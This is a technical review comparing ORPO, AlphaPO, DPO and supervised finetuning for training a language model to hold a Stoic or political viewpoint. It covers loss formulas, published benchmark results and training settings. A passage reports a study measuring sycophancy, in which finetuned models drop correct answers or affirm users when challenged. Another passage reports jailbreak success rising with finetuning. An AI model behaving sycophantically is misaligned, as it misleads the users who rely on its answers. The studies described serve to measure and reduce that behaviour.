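Penalty = −log σ(log[odds(c) / odds(r)])

L = −log Q(c) + λ × penalty

The table shows this calculation for two cases, both with λ = 0.1. The rejected answer is more probable in the first case, and the two probabilities are swapped in the second.

| | Rejected answer ahead | Chosen answer ahead |
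|---|---|---|
| Q of the chosen answer | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Q of the rejected answer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Odds ratio, chosen to rejected | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| Penalty | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| Penalty × 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Supervised term | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Total loss | 1.03 | 0.55 |

Most of the loss comes from the supervised term in both cases. The penalty accounts for about 0.08 of the total fall of 0.49. With λ at zero, the penalty disappears and ORPO becomes plain supervised finetuning on the chosen answers. A trainer can therefore easily test what the rejected answers contribute by running the same code on the same data with λ at 0 and at 0.1.

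Hong and colleagues used odds instead of probabilities to keep the contrast mild. When the two values of Q are 0.6 and 0.4, the log of their ratio is 0.41, while the log odds ratio is 0.81. The log of the plain ratio would reach 0.81 only if the rejected answer's Q fell from 0.4 to 0.27. In their comparison on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with ranked answers, training with the plain ratio quickly pushed the rejected answers' average log-likelihood below −4 per token, which corresponds to a Q under 0.02. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

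### The two factors in ORPO's gradient

The gradient of the penalty is −δ × h, where:

δ = 1 / (1 + odds(c)/odds(r))

h = ∇log Q(c) / (1 − Q(c)) − ∇log Q(r) / (1 − Q(r))

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of weight change that raises the quantity after it. The factor δ measures how badly the model ranks the pair. It is 0.69 in the first case in the table and 0.31 in the second, and it approaches zero as the model ranks the chosen answer further above the rejected one. The factor h is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

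The published formula leaves out the minus sign. Dividing by 1 − Q also strengthens the gradient more when an answer is probable, not when it is improbable as the paper describes. It multiplies the gradient by about 1.1 when Q is 0.1 and by 10 when Q is 0.9.

In the first case in the table, the supervised term pushes the chosen answer's log Q up with a strength of 1. With λ at 0.1, the penalty adds 0.12 and pushes the rejected answer's log Q down with a strength of 0.17. So even when the model ranks a pair wrongly, most of the update comes from the supervised term.

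The push against the rejected answer is larger when the model gives that answer a high probability. Suppose the chosen answer is a passage of Seneca with a Q of 0.1 and the rejected one is the model's own default reply with a Q of 0.8. The downward push is then 0.49, nearly three times as strong. This helps if the trainer wants to break the assistant's habits, but if the two answers differ mainly in style, most of the push changes the style.

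### What the weight on the penalty does

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ and tracked the log-likelihoods:

| λ | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rose | Did not fall, and stayed close to the chosen ones |
| 0.5 | Rose | Fell |
| 1.0 | Fell | Fell further |

The penalty was originally meant to keep rejected answers from becoming more probable, but at 0.1, a common setting, it did not make them less probable. At 1.0 it produced the same displacement as DPO. The right value depends on the model. In another run at 1.0, OPT-350M's rejected answers became less probable, while its chosen answers became more probable by about as much as under supervised finetuning alone.

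On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the Mistral model with λ at 1.0 did better than the one at 0.1 on role-play and the humanities, but worse on mathematics, reasoning and extracting information. A persona is closer to role-play than to mathematics, so a trainer could reasonably try values above 0.1. However, the comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and a model that does better at role-play won't necessarily reproduce a doctrine more accurately.

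The name "beta" can cause mistakes because it refers to different settings in DPO and ORPO. In DPO, raising beta keeps the model closer to the reference model. TRL, a widely used training library, also uses "beta" for ORPO's λ, but ORPO has no reference model, and raising λ strengthens the penalty on rejected answers. Diehl's *Fine-tuning with ORPO and Unsloth* sets λ to 0.1 in a worked example.

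### ORPO's original results

Hong and colleagues tested ORPO on models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters. For three sizes of OPT, they trained a separate reward model and counted how often it preferred ORPO's answers to those from other methods:

| Model | Against SFT, HH-RLHF | Against DPO, HH-RLHF | Against SFT, UltraFeedback | Against DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 84.0% | 41.7% | 73.2% | 48.8% |
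| OPT-350M | 82.7% | 49.4% | 80.5% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 78.0% | 70.9% | 69.4% | 57.8% |

ORPO clearly beat supervised finetuning, but clearly beat DPO only at the largest of these sizes. The reward model was trained on preferences from the same datasets, so these figures measure how well each method fitted the preferences in the data.

The larger models were tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model's score is the percentage of its answers that GPT-4 Turbo judges better than GPT-4's. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 6.35 per cent with ORPO, 0.78 per cent with supervised finetuning followed by DPO, and 0.11 per cent with supervised finetuning alone. Llama 2 7B scored 9.44 per cent with ORPO, while Meta's chat version scored 4.96 per cent. The best Mistral model scored 12.20 per cent, compared with 10.99 per cent for Zephyr β, which other researchers had trained from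 the same base model with supervised finetuning and DPO.

Some of the comparisons were weak. When the team itself trained Llama 2 with supervised finetuning and DPO, the outputs were too poor to evaluate, which suggests a problem with that run more than a limit of DPO. ORPO also ran for up to ten passes through the data, compared with one for supervised finetuning and three for DPO.

When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the ORPO models' answers were more alike than the DPO models' answers. For Phi-2, the average similarity was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO. Answers to different questions, however, were less alike under ORPO than under DPO. A Stoic model trained with ORPO might therefore repeat itself when a user asks the same question again, but it would not necessarily give similar answers to different questions.

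These models are now several generations old, and the tests measured general helpfulness. The results explain why ORPO became popular, but they don't show that it instils a philosophy better than DPO does.

### AlphaPO and the shape of the reward

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, start from SimPO, a method that compares the average log-likelihoods of the two answers without a reference. AlphaPO changes how much a given difference in probability counts. It gives each answer a reward:

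R(y) = β × (1 − Q(y)^−α) / α

The loss then compares the rewards:

L = −log σ(R(c) − R(r) − γ)

Q is the same length-normalised probability as in ORPO, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. As α approaches zero, R becomes β × log Q, which is SimPO's reward. The table shows the difference in reward for two pairs, with β set to 1. In both pairs, the chosen answer is 1.5 times as probable as the rejected one.

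| α | Q of 0.6 against 0.4 | Q of 0.06 against 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 8.33 |

When α is zero, only the ratio matters. A positive α gives more weight to differences between improbable answers, and a negative α gives them less.

The effect of α on training depends on whether the model already ranks a pair correctly. Gupta and colleagues calculated the gradient for a toy pair of each kind. For the correctly ranked pair, it was 1.26 with α at 0, 1.63 at 0.25, 0.44 at 1 and practically zero at 2. For the wrongly ranked pair, it grew throughout, from 3.41 at 0 to 383 at 2. A large positive α therefore stops training on pairs the model has learned and greatly strengthens it on pairs it hasn't. A large negative α weakens the gradient for both.

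In experiments with Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, values of α near zero changed the probabilities most, and values far from zero in either direction changed them less. Khan and colleagues say that lower values sharpen the contrast and higher values make updates more cautious, but this omits that strongly negative values also produced smaller changes.

The best settings were small, 0.25 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and 0.1 for Gemma 2 9B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for answer length, the win rates were:

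| Model | DPO | SimPO | AlphaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.96% | 29.71% | 33.03% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.18% | 42.05% | 45.37% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 67.83% | 73.72% | 74.13% |

The Llama figures come from the first of two datasets. On Arena-Hard, another test of helpfulness, the three methods scored within two points of one another for that Llama model, and AlphaPO came last for Gemma. The researchers tuned α for each model and did not compare AlphaPO with ORPO.

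Unlike ORPO, AlphaPO has no supervised term, so nothing in its loss directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. This difference is important when starting from a base model, which still has to learn to answer questions. Gupta and colleagues used only instruct models. Displacement can still occur with AlphaPO, although they found that a small positive α made it less severe than in SimPO.

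The software can obscure this difference. Khan and colleagues ran their preference training with TRL's ORPOTrainer and CPOTrainer. CPO includes a supervised term, so anyone who uses CPOTrainer for AlphaPO should check whether that term is switched on. Otherwise they may be testing a mixture of AlphaPO and supervised training.

### Memory, stages and data

| | DPO | ORPO | AlphaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
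| Frozen reference | Yes | No | No |
| Model runs per pair, before updating | Four | Two | Two |
| Usual stages | Supervised finetuning, then DPO | One | One, from an instruct model |
| Data | Example answers, then preference pairs | Preference pairs | Preference pairs |
| Supervised term | Optional | Built in | None |
| Main settings besides the learning rate | β | λ | α, β and γ |

DPO runs the models four times for each pair of answers, because both the trained model and the reference have to score both answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the reference adds about 16 GB of memory. A LoRA adapter can avoid most of that extra memory if the reference is the original model, because the software can switch the adapter off to get the reference's probabilities and then switch it on again. The trainer can also calculate those probabilities once, before training, and store them.

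Besides teaching the model to converse, the supervised stage before DPO makes the chosen answers more likely under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for pairs sampled from the reference model. When the pairs come from elsewhere, they recommend first finetuning on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference. This applies when a larger teacher model writes the Stoic answers. ORPO needs no separate supervised stage because it trains the model to imitate the chosen answers and to prefer them over the rejected ones in the same step.

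None of the three losses sets a minimum number of pairs, but all three need pairs that the model has not already learned to rank. Hong and colleagues used about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback to train an assistant, while Khan and colleagues used 100 to 300 to train a Stoic persona.

### A run with nothing left to learn

A hobbyist, pleyva2004, tried to train a scholastic theologian without such pairs and published the run as a negative result in *scholastic-llm DPO-v3*. The hobbyist first finetuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 377 questions and answers in the manner of Aquinas and Augustine, with citations of the Catholic Catechism. This model, described in *scholastic-llm SFT-v2 @ iter 800 (Phase 2 final)*, then went through 300 steps of DPO on about 50 pairs, with its own outputs as the chosen answers and the original Qwen's outputs as the rejected ones.

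The validation loss, computed on pairs kept out of training, was 0.000 from the first step. The model already ranked every validation pair correctly, by an average margin of 35.4. After 300 steps it scored 64 out of 120 on the hobbyist's rubric, the same as before. Scores on the four parts of the rubric rose or fell by one or two points, a small change for a test of ten prompts.

Two choices together caused this. The pairs trained the model to prefer its own style of answer to the original Qwen's, a preference it had already learned in supervised finetuning. The hobbyist also used the original Qwen as the reference instead of the finetuned model. DPO measures change from the reference, so all the change from supervised finetuning counted as progress before DPO began.

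The reported numbers fit this explanation if the margin of 35.4 already includes β, which was 0.05. The loss would then be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which rounds to 0.000, and the gradient's weighting factor would be equally small. Without β in the margin, the loss would be about 0.16. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that a DPO step changes an answer's log-likelihood in proportion to the gap between how often the answer wins its comparisons and how often the model implies it does. Here both figures were practically 100 per cent, so the gap was almost zero.

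Using the finetuned model as the reference would have corrected the starting loss but not the data. When the reference and the starting model are the same, both inner brackets in the loss are zero, so the loss starts at −log 0.5, or 0.693, whatever the pairs contain. Training would then have had a gradient, but it would mostly have made the original Qwen's answers even less probable. Better pairs would have used the finetuned model's outputs as the rejected answers and corrected versions as the chosen ones. According to the model cards, the finetuned model often cites Catechism paragraphs that don't contain what it attributes to them, so answers with corrected citations would have given it something to learn.

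A trainer can catch this kind of failure early:

- Calculate the DPO loss before the first update. If it isn't about 0.693, the reference differs from the starting model, or the code has a mistake.
- Watch the first few dozen steps. If the loss starts at 0.693 but drops almost to zero at once, the pairs are probably too easy, and a difference in style may be giving the answer away.
- Track the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers separately. Their difference alone can't reveal displacement.
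- Compare answers from before and after training on questions outside the dataset. If they are practically the same, good training metrics mean nothing.

ORPO needs a different check because it has no reference model and so no fixed starting loss. According to Diehl, TRL records the log odds ratio and the supervised loss as separate values. If Q starts at 0.9 for the chosen answers and 0.1 for the rejected ones, the penalty is only 0.012, and a λ of 0.1 reduces it to 0.001. The total loss may still fall steadily as the model learns to imitate the chosen answers, but the rejected answers contribute almost nothing, so the training is effectively supervised finetuning.

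## Choosing between supervised and preference training

Preference training takes more work than supervised finetuning because someone has to write or generate the rejected answers. The extra work is worthwhile only if a model trained on both chosen and rejected answers ends up closer to the target viewpoint than one trained on the chosen answers alone. Five recent studies address this question, but only one trains viewpoints with both methods on the same chosen answers.

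### ORPO against AlphaPO on Stoic texts

*StoicLLM* is the study closest to the running example, and it isn't the one with that comparison. Khan and colleagues varied the starting model, the preference method and the number of examples. They then asked every version the same 100 open-ended questions about modern life, and each of three judges scored every answer three times. These are the average totals out of 40:

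| Version | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction only | 27.79 | 17.65 |
| ORPO, 100 examples | 28.46 | 18.66 |
| ORPO, 200 examples | 28.37 | 21.49 |
| ORPO, 300 examples | 28.98 | 25.13 |
| AlphaPO, 100 examples | 28.54 | 18.55 |
| AlphaPO, 200 examples | 29.30 | 19.82 |
| AlphaPO, 300 examples | 30.92 | 21.56 |
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 32.24 | 26.11 |

Khan and colleagues report that scores rose steadily with more data, but Qwen under ORPO did slightly worse with 200 examples than with 100. Every training run made three passes through its data in batches of eight, so 100 examples produced about 38 weight updates and 300 produced about 113. The runs with 300 examples therefore had three times as much training as those with 100, as well as more varied text. Someone with only 100 examples could try more passes before deciding that 100 is too few.

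AlphaPO worked better on Qwen and ORPO worked better on Llama. Khan and colleagues suggest that AlphaPO needs a capable model to make use of subtle differences, while ORPO's penalty keeps a weaker model away from bad answers. A simpler explanation is that ORPO includes a supervised term, which at common settings accounts for most of its update, and Llama had more to gain from imitation because it started much further from Stoicism. No version was trained on the chosen answers alone, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right or how much of any gain came from the rejected answers.

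The scores on separate criteria, each out of 5, show where Qwen improved:

| Criterion | Instruction only | ORPO, 300 | AlphaPO, 300 | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue as the highest good | 3.62 | 4.23 | 4.09 | 4.12 |
| Indifference to externals | 3.57 | 3.83 | 3.92 | 4.72 |
| Rational self-governance | 4.36 | 4.55 | 4.76 | 4.89 |
| Acceptance of fate | 3.07 | 2.96 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
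| Mastery over passions | 3.85 | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.11 |
| Duty to the human community | 1.78 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 1.82 |
| Stoic vocabulary | 3.93 | 4.24 | 4.69 | 4.85 |
| Resemblance to ancient Stoic style | 3.63 | 3.30 | 3.88 | 4.25 |

More than half of the prompt's lead over AlphaPO comes from scores for indifference to externals. For Llama, nearly all of the prompt's lead over the best trained version comes from scores for vocabulary. Llama's totals on the six philosophical criteria were nearly equal, at 18.35 out of 30 after ORPO and 18.43 with examples in its prompt. Qwen's style became less like that of Seneca and Epictetus after ORPO, even though the chosen answers in training were their words.

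Small models' low scores on duty to the human community could come partly from the test questions. Khan and colleagues conclude that the models lack the knowledge, since neither training nor examples helped much. But the rubric gives a 1 when an answer omits the theme, and one question asks how to manage screen time without feeling left out, which a sound Stoic answer could address without mentioning humanity. A fairer test would ask about refugees or taxes.

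One mistake in the sample answers matters more for this report. When asked about screen time, the Llama model trained with ORPO on 300 examples supports its advice with a quotation it attributes to Lucretius, an Epicurean poet. One answer is weak evidence, but an average total can't show this kind of confusion.

The training prompts also contained the instruction used in the test prompts, "Be a stoic philosopher," so the models may have learned to be more Stoic only when that sentence is present.

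### The same chosen answers, with and without rejected ones

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the rejected answers. The researchers trained four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer as each of 13 American political and social groups would, such as Republicans, women or people with low incomes. For each of the 52 combinations of model and group, they trained one adapter by supervised finetuning on the chosen answers and another by DPO on the full pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

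The data came from Pew Research Center surveys. A language model turned each survey question into a message a user might send an assistant, and wrote short replies that each argued for one of the question's answer options. The chosen reply argued for the option the group picked most often, and the rejected reply argued for a different one. The same model wrote both replies under the same instructions, so they differed mainly in opinion. The pairs in *StoicLLM*, by contrast, differed in style throughout.

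For 265 questions left out of training, Zhao and colleagues calculated which option's replies had the highest average probability under each model. They counted a match if this was the group's most common answer. They also looked separately at questions on which two groups' most common answers differed:

| Share of questions | Before training | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks its own group's answer, all questions | 40% | 45% | 47% |
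| Model picks its own group's answer, where groups differ | 29.1% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Model picks the other group's answer, where groups differ | 29.1% | 30.3% | 28.0% |

DPO produced the larger gain in 83 per cent of the 52 combinations. The last row matters most for a viewpoint that closely resembles others. Supervised finetuning made the models slightly more likely to give the other group's answer, while DPO made them slightly less likely to. One would expect this if imitating the chosen answers also makes similar answers more likely, and contrasting them with rejected answers counteracts that effect.

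The comparison still has several weaknesses:

- The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ for supervised finetuning and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO, and the researchers didn't tune either for each group.
- They trained each adapter once, so the results don't show how much a second run would differ.
- Each question had at most nine different chosen replies, from which they drew 30 pairs. Supervised finetuning therefore repeated the same text, while DPO could set it against a new alternative.
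- The test compares the probabilities of prepared replies, which is close to what DPO trains a model to do. A model could rank the replies correctly and still write something else.

None of these weaknesses cancels the result, but they make it weaker evidence about what a model would write in conversation.

Zhao and colleagues also measured sycophancy, the tendency to sacrifice accuracy to agree with or flatter users. Training on a group's opinions might teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. One set of tests used Reddit posts in which the poster described a conflict and other users judged the poster to be in the wrong. A model judge scored the replies from 1 to 5 for how much they hedged, how strongly they affirmed the poster and how fully they accepted the poster's account.

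Supervised finetuning reduced hedging by more than a point in all 52 combinations. It also reduced affirmation in 81 per cent of them, but increased the models' acceptance of the author's account in nearly all. DPO barely changed any of the three scores.

The factual tests were more mixed, so a trainer can't assume that DPO will make a particular model less sycophantic than supervised training would. When a user doubted a correct answer or suggested a wrong one, the supervised models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy and the DPO models lost 5.1. When a user simply challenged an answer, supervised versions of OLMo 3 7B changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 15.8 per cent of questions, against 7.3 per cent for DPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, DPO did worse, at 23.3 per cent against 18.2 per cent for the supervised versions.

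The researchers suggest that DPO changes the model less because its frozen reference holds the model near its starting point. It may also be because the chosen and rejected replies were equally blunt, so the contrast between them didn't train the model to be blunter, whereas supervised training copied the bluntness along with the opinion. If the second explanation is right, a trainer who closely matches the style of the two replies in each Stoic pair will teach doctrine with DPO but leave the model's voice mostly unchanged. A trainer who also wants to change the voice should keep a supervised stage or a supervised term in the loss.

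The study also tested a prompted version, which barely improved the match with each group. But the one-line prompt told the model that the user belonged to the group and didn't ask it to answer as a member would, so the poor result isn't evidence that prompting works worse than training.

### Whether imitation leaves the neutral default in place

Another argument for preference training is that imitation can't remove an assistant's habit of neutrality. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) make this argument in *Digital Pantheon*, which simulates the coalition talks after the 2019 Flemish election. They wanted each party's model to keep defending its platform under pressure from the others.

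Gemma 3 27B processed each manifesto in pieces. For every policy it found, it generated a question a citizen might ask, a chosen answer that defended the policy in the first person, and a rejected answer that either argued from an opposing ideology or refused to take a position. The researchers then finetuned Gemma on a party's chosen answers and continued with DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, using the supervised model as the reference model.

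One argument for DPO over supervised finetuning assumes that an instruct model has a strong tendency to answer political questions neutrally, like an encyclopedia. Supervised finetuning raises the probability of partisan answers but doesn't train against neutral ones. The model therefore learns a partisan style but keeps its neutral default, and returns to it when someone challenges it. DPO weakens that default by including neutral answers among the rejected ones.

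The methods differ less than the argument implies. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so making partisan answers more likely makes some other answers less likely. It takes an experiment to find out whether the neutral answers lose enough probability, and the paper has no ablation, which would remove one part of the system to see what it contributes. Van Mulders and colleagues list ablations of supervised training, DPO and document retrieval as future work.

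The simulation can't replace an ablation of supervised finetuning and DPO, because all the party models went through both stages and looked up passages from their manifestos during the talks. The final agreements contained measures that at least partly matched the real coalition agreement 45.8 per cent of the time, but this is a result for the whole system. In early tests, an untrained model acting as chair favoured moderate parties, and a party-trained chair didn't. That comparison shows an effect of training, but not which stage caused it, since the trained chair had been through both.

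Other experiments are evidence against the strong form of the claim. Dierking and colleagues made Llama 3.1 take one side by default with supervised finetuning alone. In the study of American groups, supervised finetuning reduced hedging in every combination, while DPO hardly changed it. The DPO pairs had no neutral rejected answers. This suggests that preference training weakens neutrality when the rejected answers are neutral, and that using a preference method isn't enough by itself.

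The claim could still be true of trained opinions. Zhao and colleagues challenged their models only on factual questions, so they didn't test whether a supervised model abandons its opinions sooner than a DPO model when a user argues with it.

*PersonaArena* reports scores after supervised finetuning and again after preference training, though for role-play instead of a worldview. The researchers first finetuned Qwen3 8B on 1,228 responses from highly rated role-plays, which raised its average score by about 22 per cent. They then ran DPO on 665 pairs, which raised the score by a further 5 per cent. Most of the extra gain was in the variety of the character's interactions and its ability to adapt. The second gain may come partly from contrasting preferred and rejected responses, but the model also received more training, and the researchers didn't test a version given the same amount of extra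 supervised training instead. The judges' scores also determined which role-plays went into the training data, so part of both gains may be a better fit to those judges' preferences.

### Which methods disturb the existing persona

Training can also change a model's persona when nobody intends it to. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training methods on harmless material with no viewpoint to teach: school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. Besides supervised finetuning, DPO and ORPO, they tested:

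- KL-regularised finetuning, which adds a penalty when the model's token probabilities move away from those of the original model
- conditional finetuning, which puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before the prompt
- inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model is less likely to learn the behaviour as a general habit

All the methods used the same size of adapter and the same learning rate. The amount of training ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens.

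The researchers measured persona drift with questions about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with small and medium token budgets, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, supervised finetuning, DPO and inoculation prompting all made the model agree more with statements that express these traits. ORPO and KL-regularised finetuning produced no statistically significant drift at any budget.

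At 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, adversarial prompts got past the model's safety training about equally often whichever method was used. Differences appeared at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, and the models trained with supervised finetuning and DPO became vulnerable fastest. At 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the attacks succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time against the ORPO model and 9.3 per cent against the model trained with inoculation prompting. But the ORPO model solved only 60.0 per cent of the maths problems, while the inoculation-prompted model solved 73.5 per cent.

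The evidence on vulnerability is less consistent than the evidence on drift. Averaged over all budgets on the mathematics data, ORPO had the lowest attack success rate, at 6.8 per cent, and KL-regularised finetuning had the highest, at 11.5 per cent. On the other three datasets, all six methods were between 10.8 and 12.4 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. These averages include small budgets, where the methods were unlikely to differ much, so they could understate a difference at larger budgets. They still don't support the idea that a KL penalty makes a model safer.

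ORPO's loss function may not explain its stability. The rejected answers for ORPO and DPO included unsafe responses, so both methods trained the model against such responses, while supervised finetuning did not. DPO still drifted, so this difference can't be the whole explanation. Models trained with ORPO also learned less mathematics at small budgets, so some of their stability may come from learning less overall. The paper's formula for DPO also omits the frozen reference model, and its formula for ORPO uses a difference in log-likelihoods instead of the odds ratio. If the code follows these formulas, the experiment didn't test either method in its standard form.

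The token budgets help a trainer judge when drift might become a concern. Three hundred 200-word passages contain about 80,000 tokens, so three epochs use about 240,000, which is less than the amount at which drift became clear. Open Character Training used far more, around 14 million tokens per character. The comparison is rough because a persona dataset may change a persona after fewer tokens than maths problems do.

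A method that keeps a persona stable may be the wrong one for changing it. A KL penalty penalizes every departure from the original model, including the move away from neutrality that a trainer wants when teaching a Stoic worldview. The penalty is more useful in later training, when the model already has the right viewpoint and the trainer wants to teach it something else.

### A fair test of what the rejected answers add

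Running ORPO with its penalty weight, λ, at zero as well as above it makes a clean comparison possible. The trainer can keep the same chosen answers throughout and change only the penalty and the rejected answers:

| Rejected answer | λ | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 0 | Imitation alone |
| A Stoic answer to a different question | 0.1 and 0.5 | Whether any penalty helps, even one with no lesson about doctrine |
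| The starting model's default reply | 0.1 and 0.5 | Contrast with the assistant's habits |
| An answer from an opposing view | 0.1 and 0.5 | Contrast with a distant doctrine |
| A close neighbour's answer | 0.1 and 0.5 | Contrast with a similar doctrine |

Two values of λ are necessary because Hong and colleagues found that the rejected answers didn't become less likely when λ was 0.1, so a failure at that value alone could just mean that the penalty was too weak.

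Everything else except the learning rate should stay the same, including the starting model, the prompts, the adapter and the number of updates. The penalty adds to the gradient, so a rate that suits imitation may be too high for the other versions, and the trainer should try the same few rates on each. Each version needs at least three runs with different random seeds. The answers in a pair should match in style and length, except for the default replies, which will differ in both as part of what they test.

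The models should then answer discriminating questions, on which a Stoic and a follower of a neighbouring school would disagree, with no mention of Stoicism in the prompt. Some of those questions should involve a neighbouring school that never appeared in training. For example, if the rejected answers were Aristotelian and Epicurean, and the model improves on questions involving those two schools but still gives Cynic answers about wealth, it has learned to avoid two particular mistakes without learning much more about Stoicism.

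If the neighbour version does no better than imitation alone, its rejected answers weren't worth writing. If it does better but the version with mismatched Stoic answers does equally well, the improvement didn't come from doctrine. Writing neighbour answers is worth the effort if that version beats imitation alone and the versions with mismatched, default and opposing answers.

The test needs roughly 290 questions per version of the model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 80 per cent correct, if the answers are independent. Asking every version the same questions and comparing the results question by question usually reduces that number.

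None of the five studies ran this test, though someone else may have. Zhao and colleagues came closest because they trained on the same chosen answers with and without rejected ones. However, they used DPO and only one kind of rejected answer. Hong and colleagues varied λ, but used general helpfulness data and the same pairs each time.

The experiment wouldn't take much computing. The nine versions with three seeds each make 27 runs. With 600 pairs and three passes per run, they would process 48,600 pairs in total, less than twice the 28,170 in a single political run by Zhao and colleagues. Trying three learning rates would triple the total. Writing and checking the four sets of rejected answers would probably take longer than the training.

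### Published settings

The table gives the settings used in these studies and in the supervised stage of Open Character Training. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of each weight change separately. QLoRA trains an ordinary LoRA adapter on top of a compressed copy of the model. The batch is the number of examples per update.

| Study and method | Model size | Adapter | Learning rate | Passes | Batch | Data |
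|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, ORPO and AlphaPO | 3–4B | DoRA, rank not stated | 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 8 | 100–300 pairs |
| Zhao and colleagues, supervised | 3–8B | LoRA, rank 16 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 16 | 13,500–28,170 answers |
| Zhao and colleagues, DPO | 3–8B | LoRA, rank 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 16 | 13,500–28,170 pairs |
| Van Mulders and colleagues, supervised | 27B | QLoRA, 4-bit | Not stated | 5 | 2 | Not stated |
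| Van Mulders and colleagues, DPO | 27B | QLoRA, 4-bit | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 1 | Not stated |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues, all six methods | 2–9B | LoRA, rank 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Until the token budget ran out | 2 | 25,000–800,000 tokens |
| Maiya and colleagues, supervised stage | 4–8B | LoRA, rank 64 | Probably 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 32 | 12,000 reflections and conversations |

Both DPO runs in the table use a β of 0.1. Vennemeyer and colleagues weighted ORPO's contrast term at 0.05, and Khan and colleagues don't state the weight they used.

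Common optimisers change each weight at every update by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a crude measure of how far training can move a model. Khan and colleagues made about 113 updates at 10⁻⁵ with their largest dataset. The political DPO runs made about 1,760 at half that rate, so by that measure they could move the model roughly eight times as far. The modest gains on Qwen in *StoicLLM* may therefore partly reflect a short run. If a trainer copies its settings and sees little change, a higher rate or more passes is worth trying before concluding that the data is at fault.

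### A procedure for choosing

How much data the trainer has, and of what kind, should decide the method first:

- With only books or articles, train on those and then write at least some questions and answers.
- With a few hundred good answers and no reliable rejected ones, use supervised finetuning. Default replies are a poor substitute unless they match the chosen answers in style.
- With a few hundred matched pairs, use ORPO, and run it once with λ at zero. If the penalty makes no difference on discriminating questions, leave it out.
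- With a thousand or more matched pairs, try supervised finetuning followed by DPO as well as ORPO. The thousand is a rule of thumb, since none of the five studies tested where the balance changes.

Memory is mainly a concern for DPO, which needs a frozen reference model. After a supervised stage, the trainer can still get the reference by switching off the adapter, if they first merge the supervised adapter into the model and start a new one for DPO. Compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4 also saves memory, reducing those of a 27-billion-parameter model from about 54 GB to about 13.5 GB. Even with 4-bit weights, Van Mulders and colleagues had to process one DPO pair at a time. If DPO still needs too much memory, the alternatives are ORPO or a smaller model.

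The best method can depend on the purpose. Supervised finetuning is probably enough for a distinctive voice, and it transfers manner more strongly than DPO does with matched pairs. The evidence, mainly from the study of American groups, favours training on contrasting pairs for a philosophy that users might confuse with similar ones. For making a neutral assistant take positions, supervised finetuning on committed answers is a good first step, followed by pairs that reject evasions if the assistant still avoids the question.

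When a project uses several stages, a sensible order is:

1. Score the untrained model with a detailed prompt and several examples. In *StoicLLM* this beat all the training, so it may be all the project needs.
2. Train on documents, if there are any, before training on conversations. Doing it afterwards could weaken the model's ability to follow instructions.
3. Finetune on the chosen answers, then test the result on discriminating questions before paying for any pairs.
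4. Collect the finetuned model's own mistakes as the rejected answers, and use minimally corrected versions as the chosen ones.
5. Run DPO on those pairs with the finetuned model as the reference and a lower learning rate, such as 5 × 10⁻⁶.
6. Repeat the test from step 3, and keep the earlier version if DPO hasn't improved on it.

Open Character Training runs DPO before supervised training because the DPO-trained model writes its own data for the supervised stage. None of the five studies compares this order with the reverse.

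## Measuring whether the model holds the viewpoint

Good tests of the training examine the model's advice on subjects that the training left out, and then put the model under pressure to change that advice. Asking the model what it believes is the quickest check, but a weaker one. A model trained on Stoic texts will probably reply that virtue is the only good, but an untrained model playing a Stoic would reply the same way. The answer therefore gives little idea of how the trained model will advise someone who has lost her job.

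### Questionnaires and self-description

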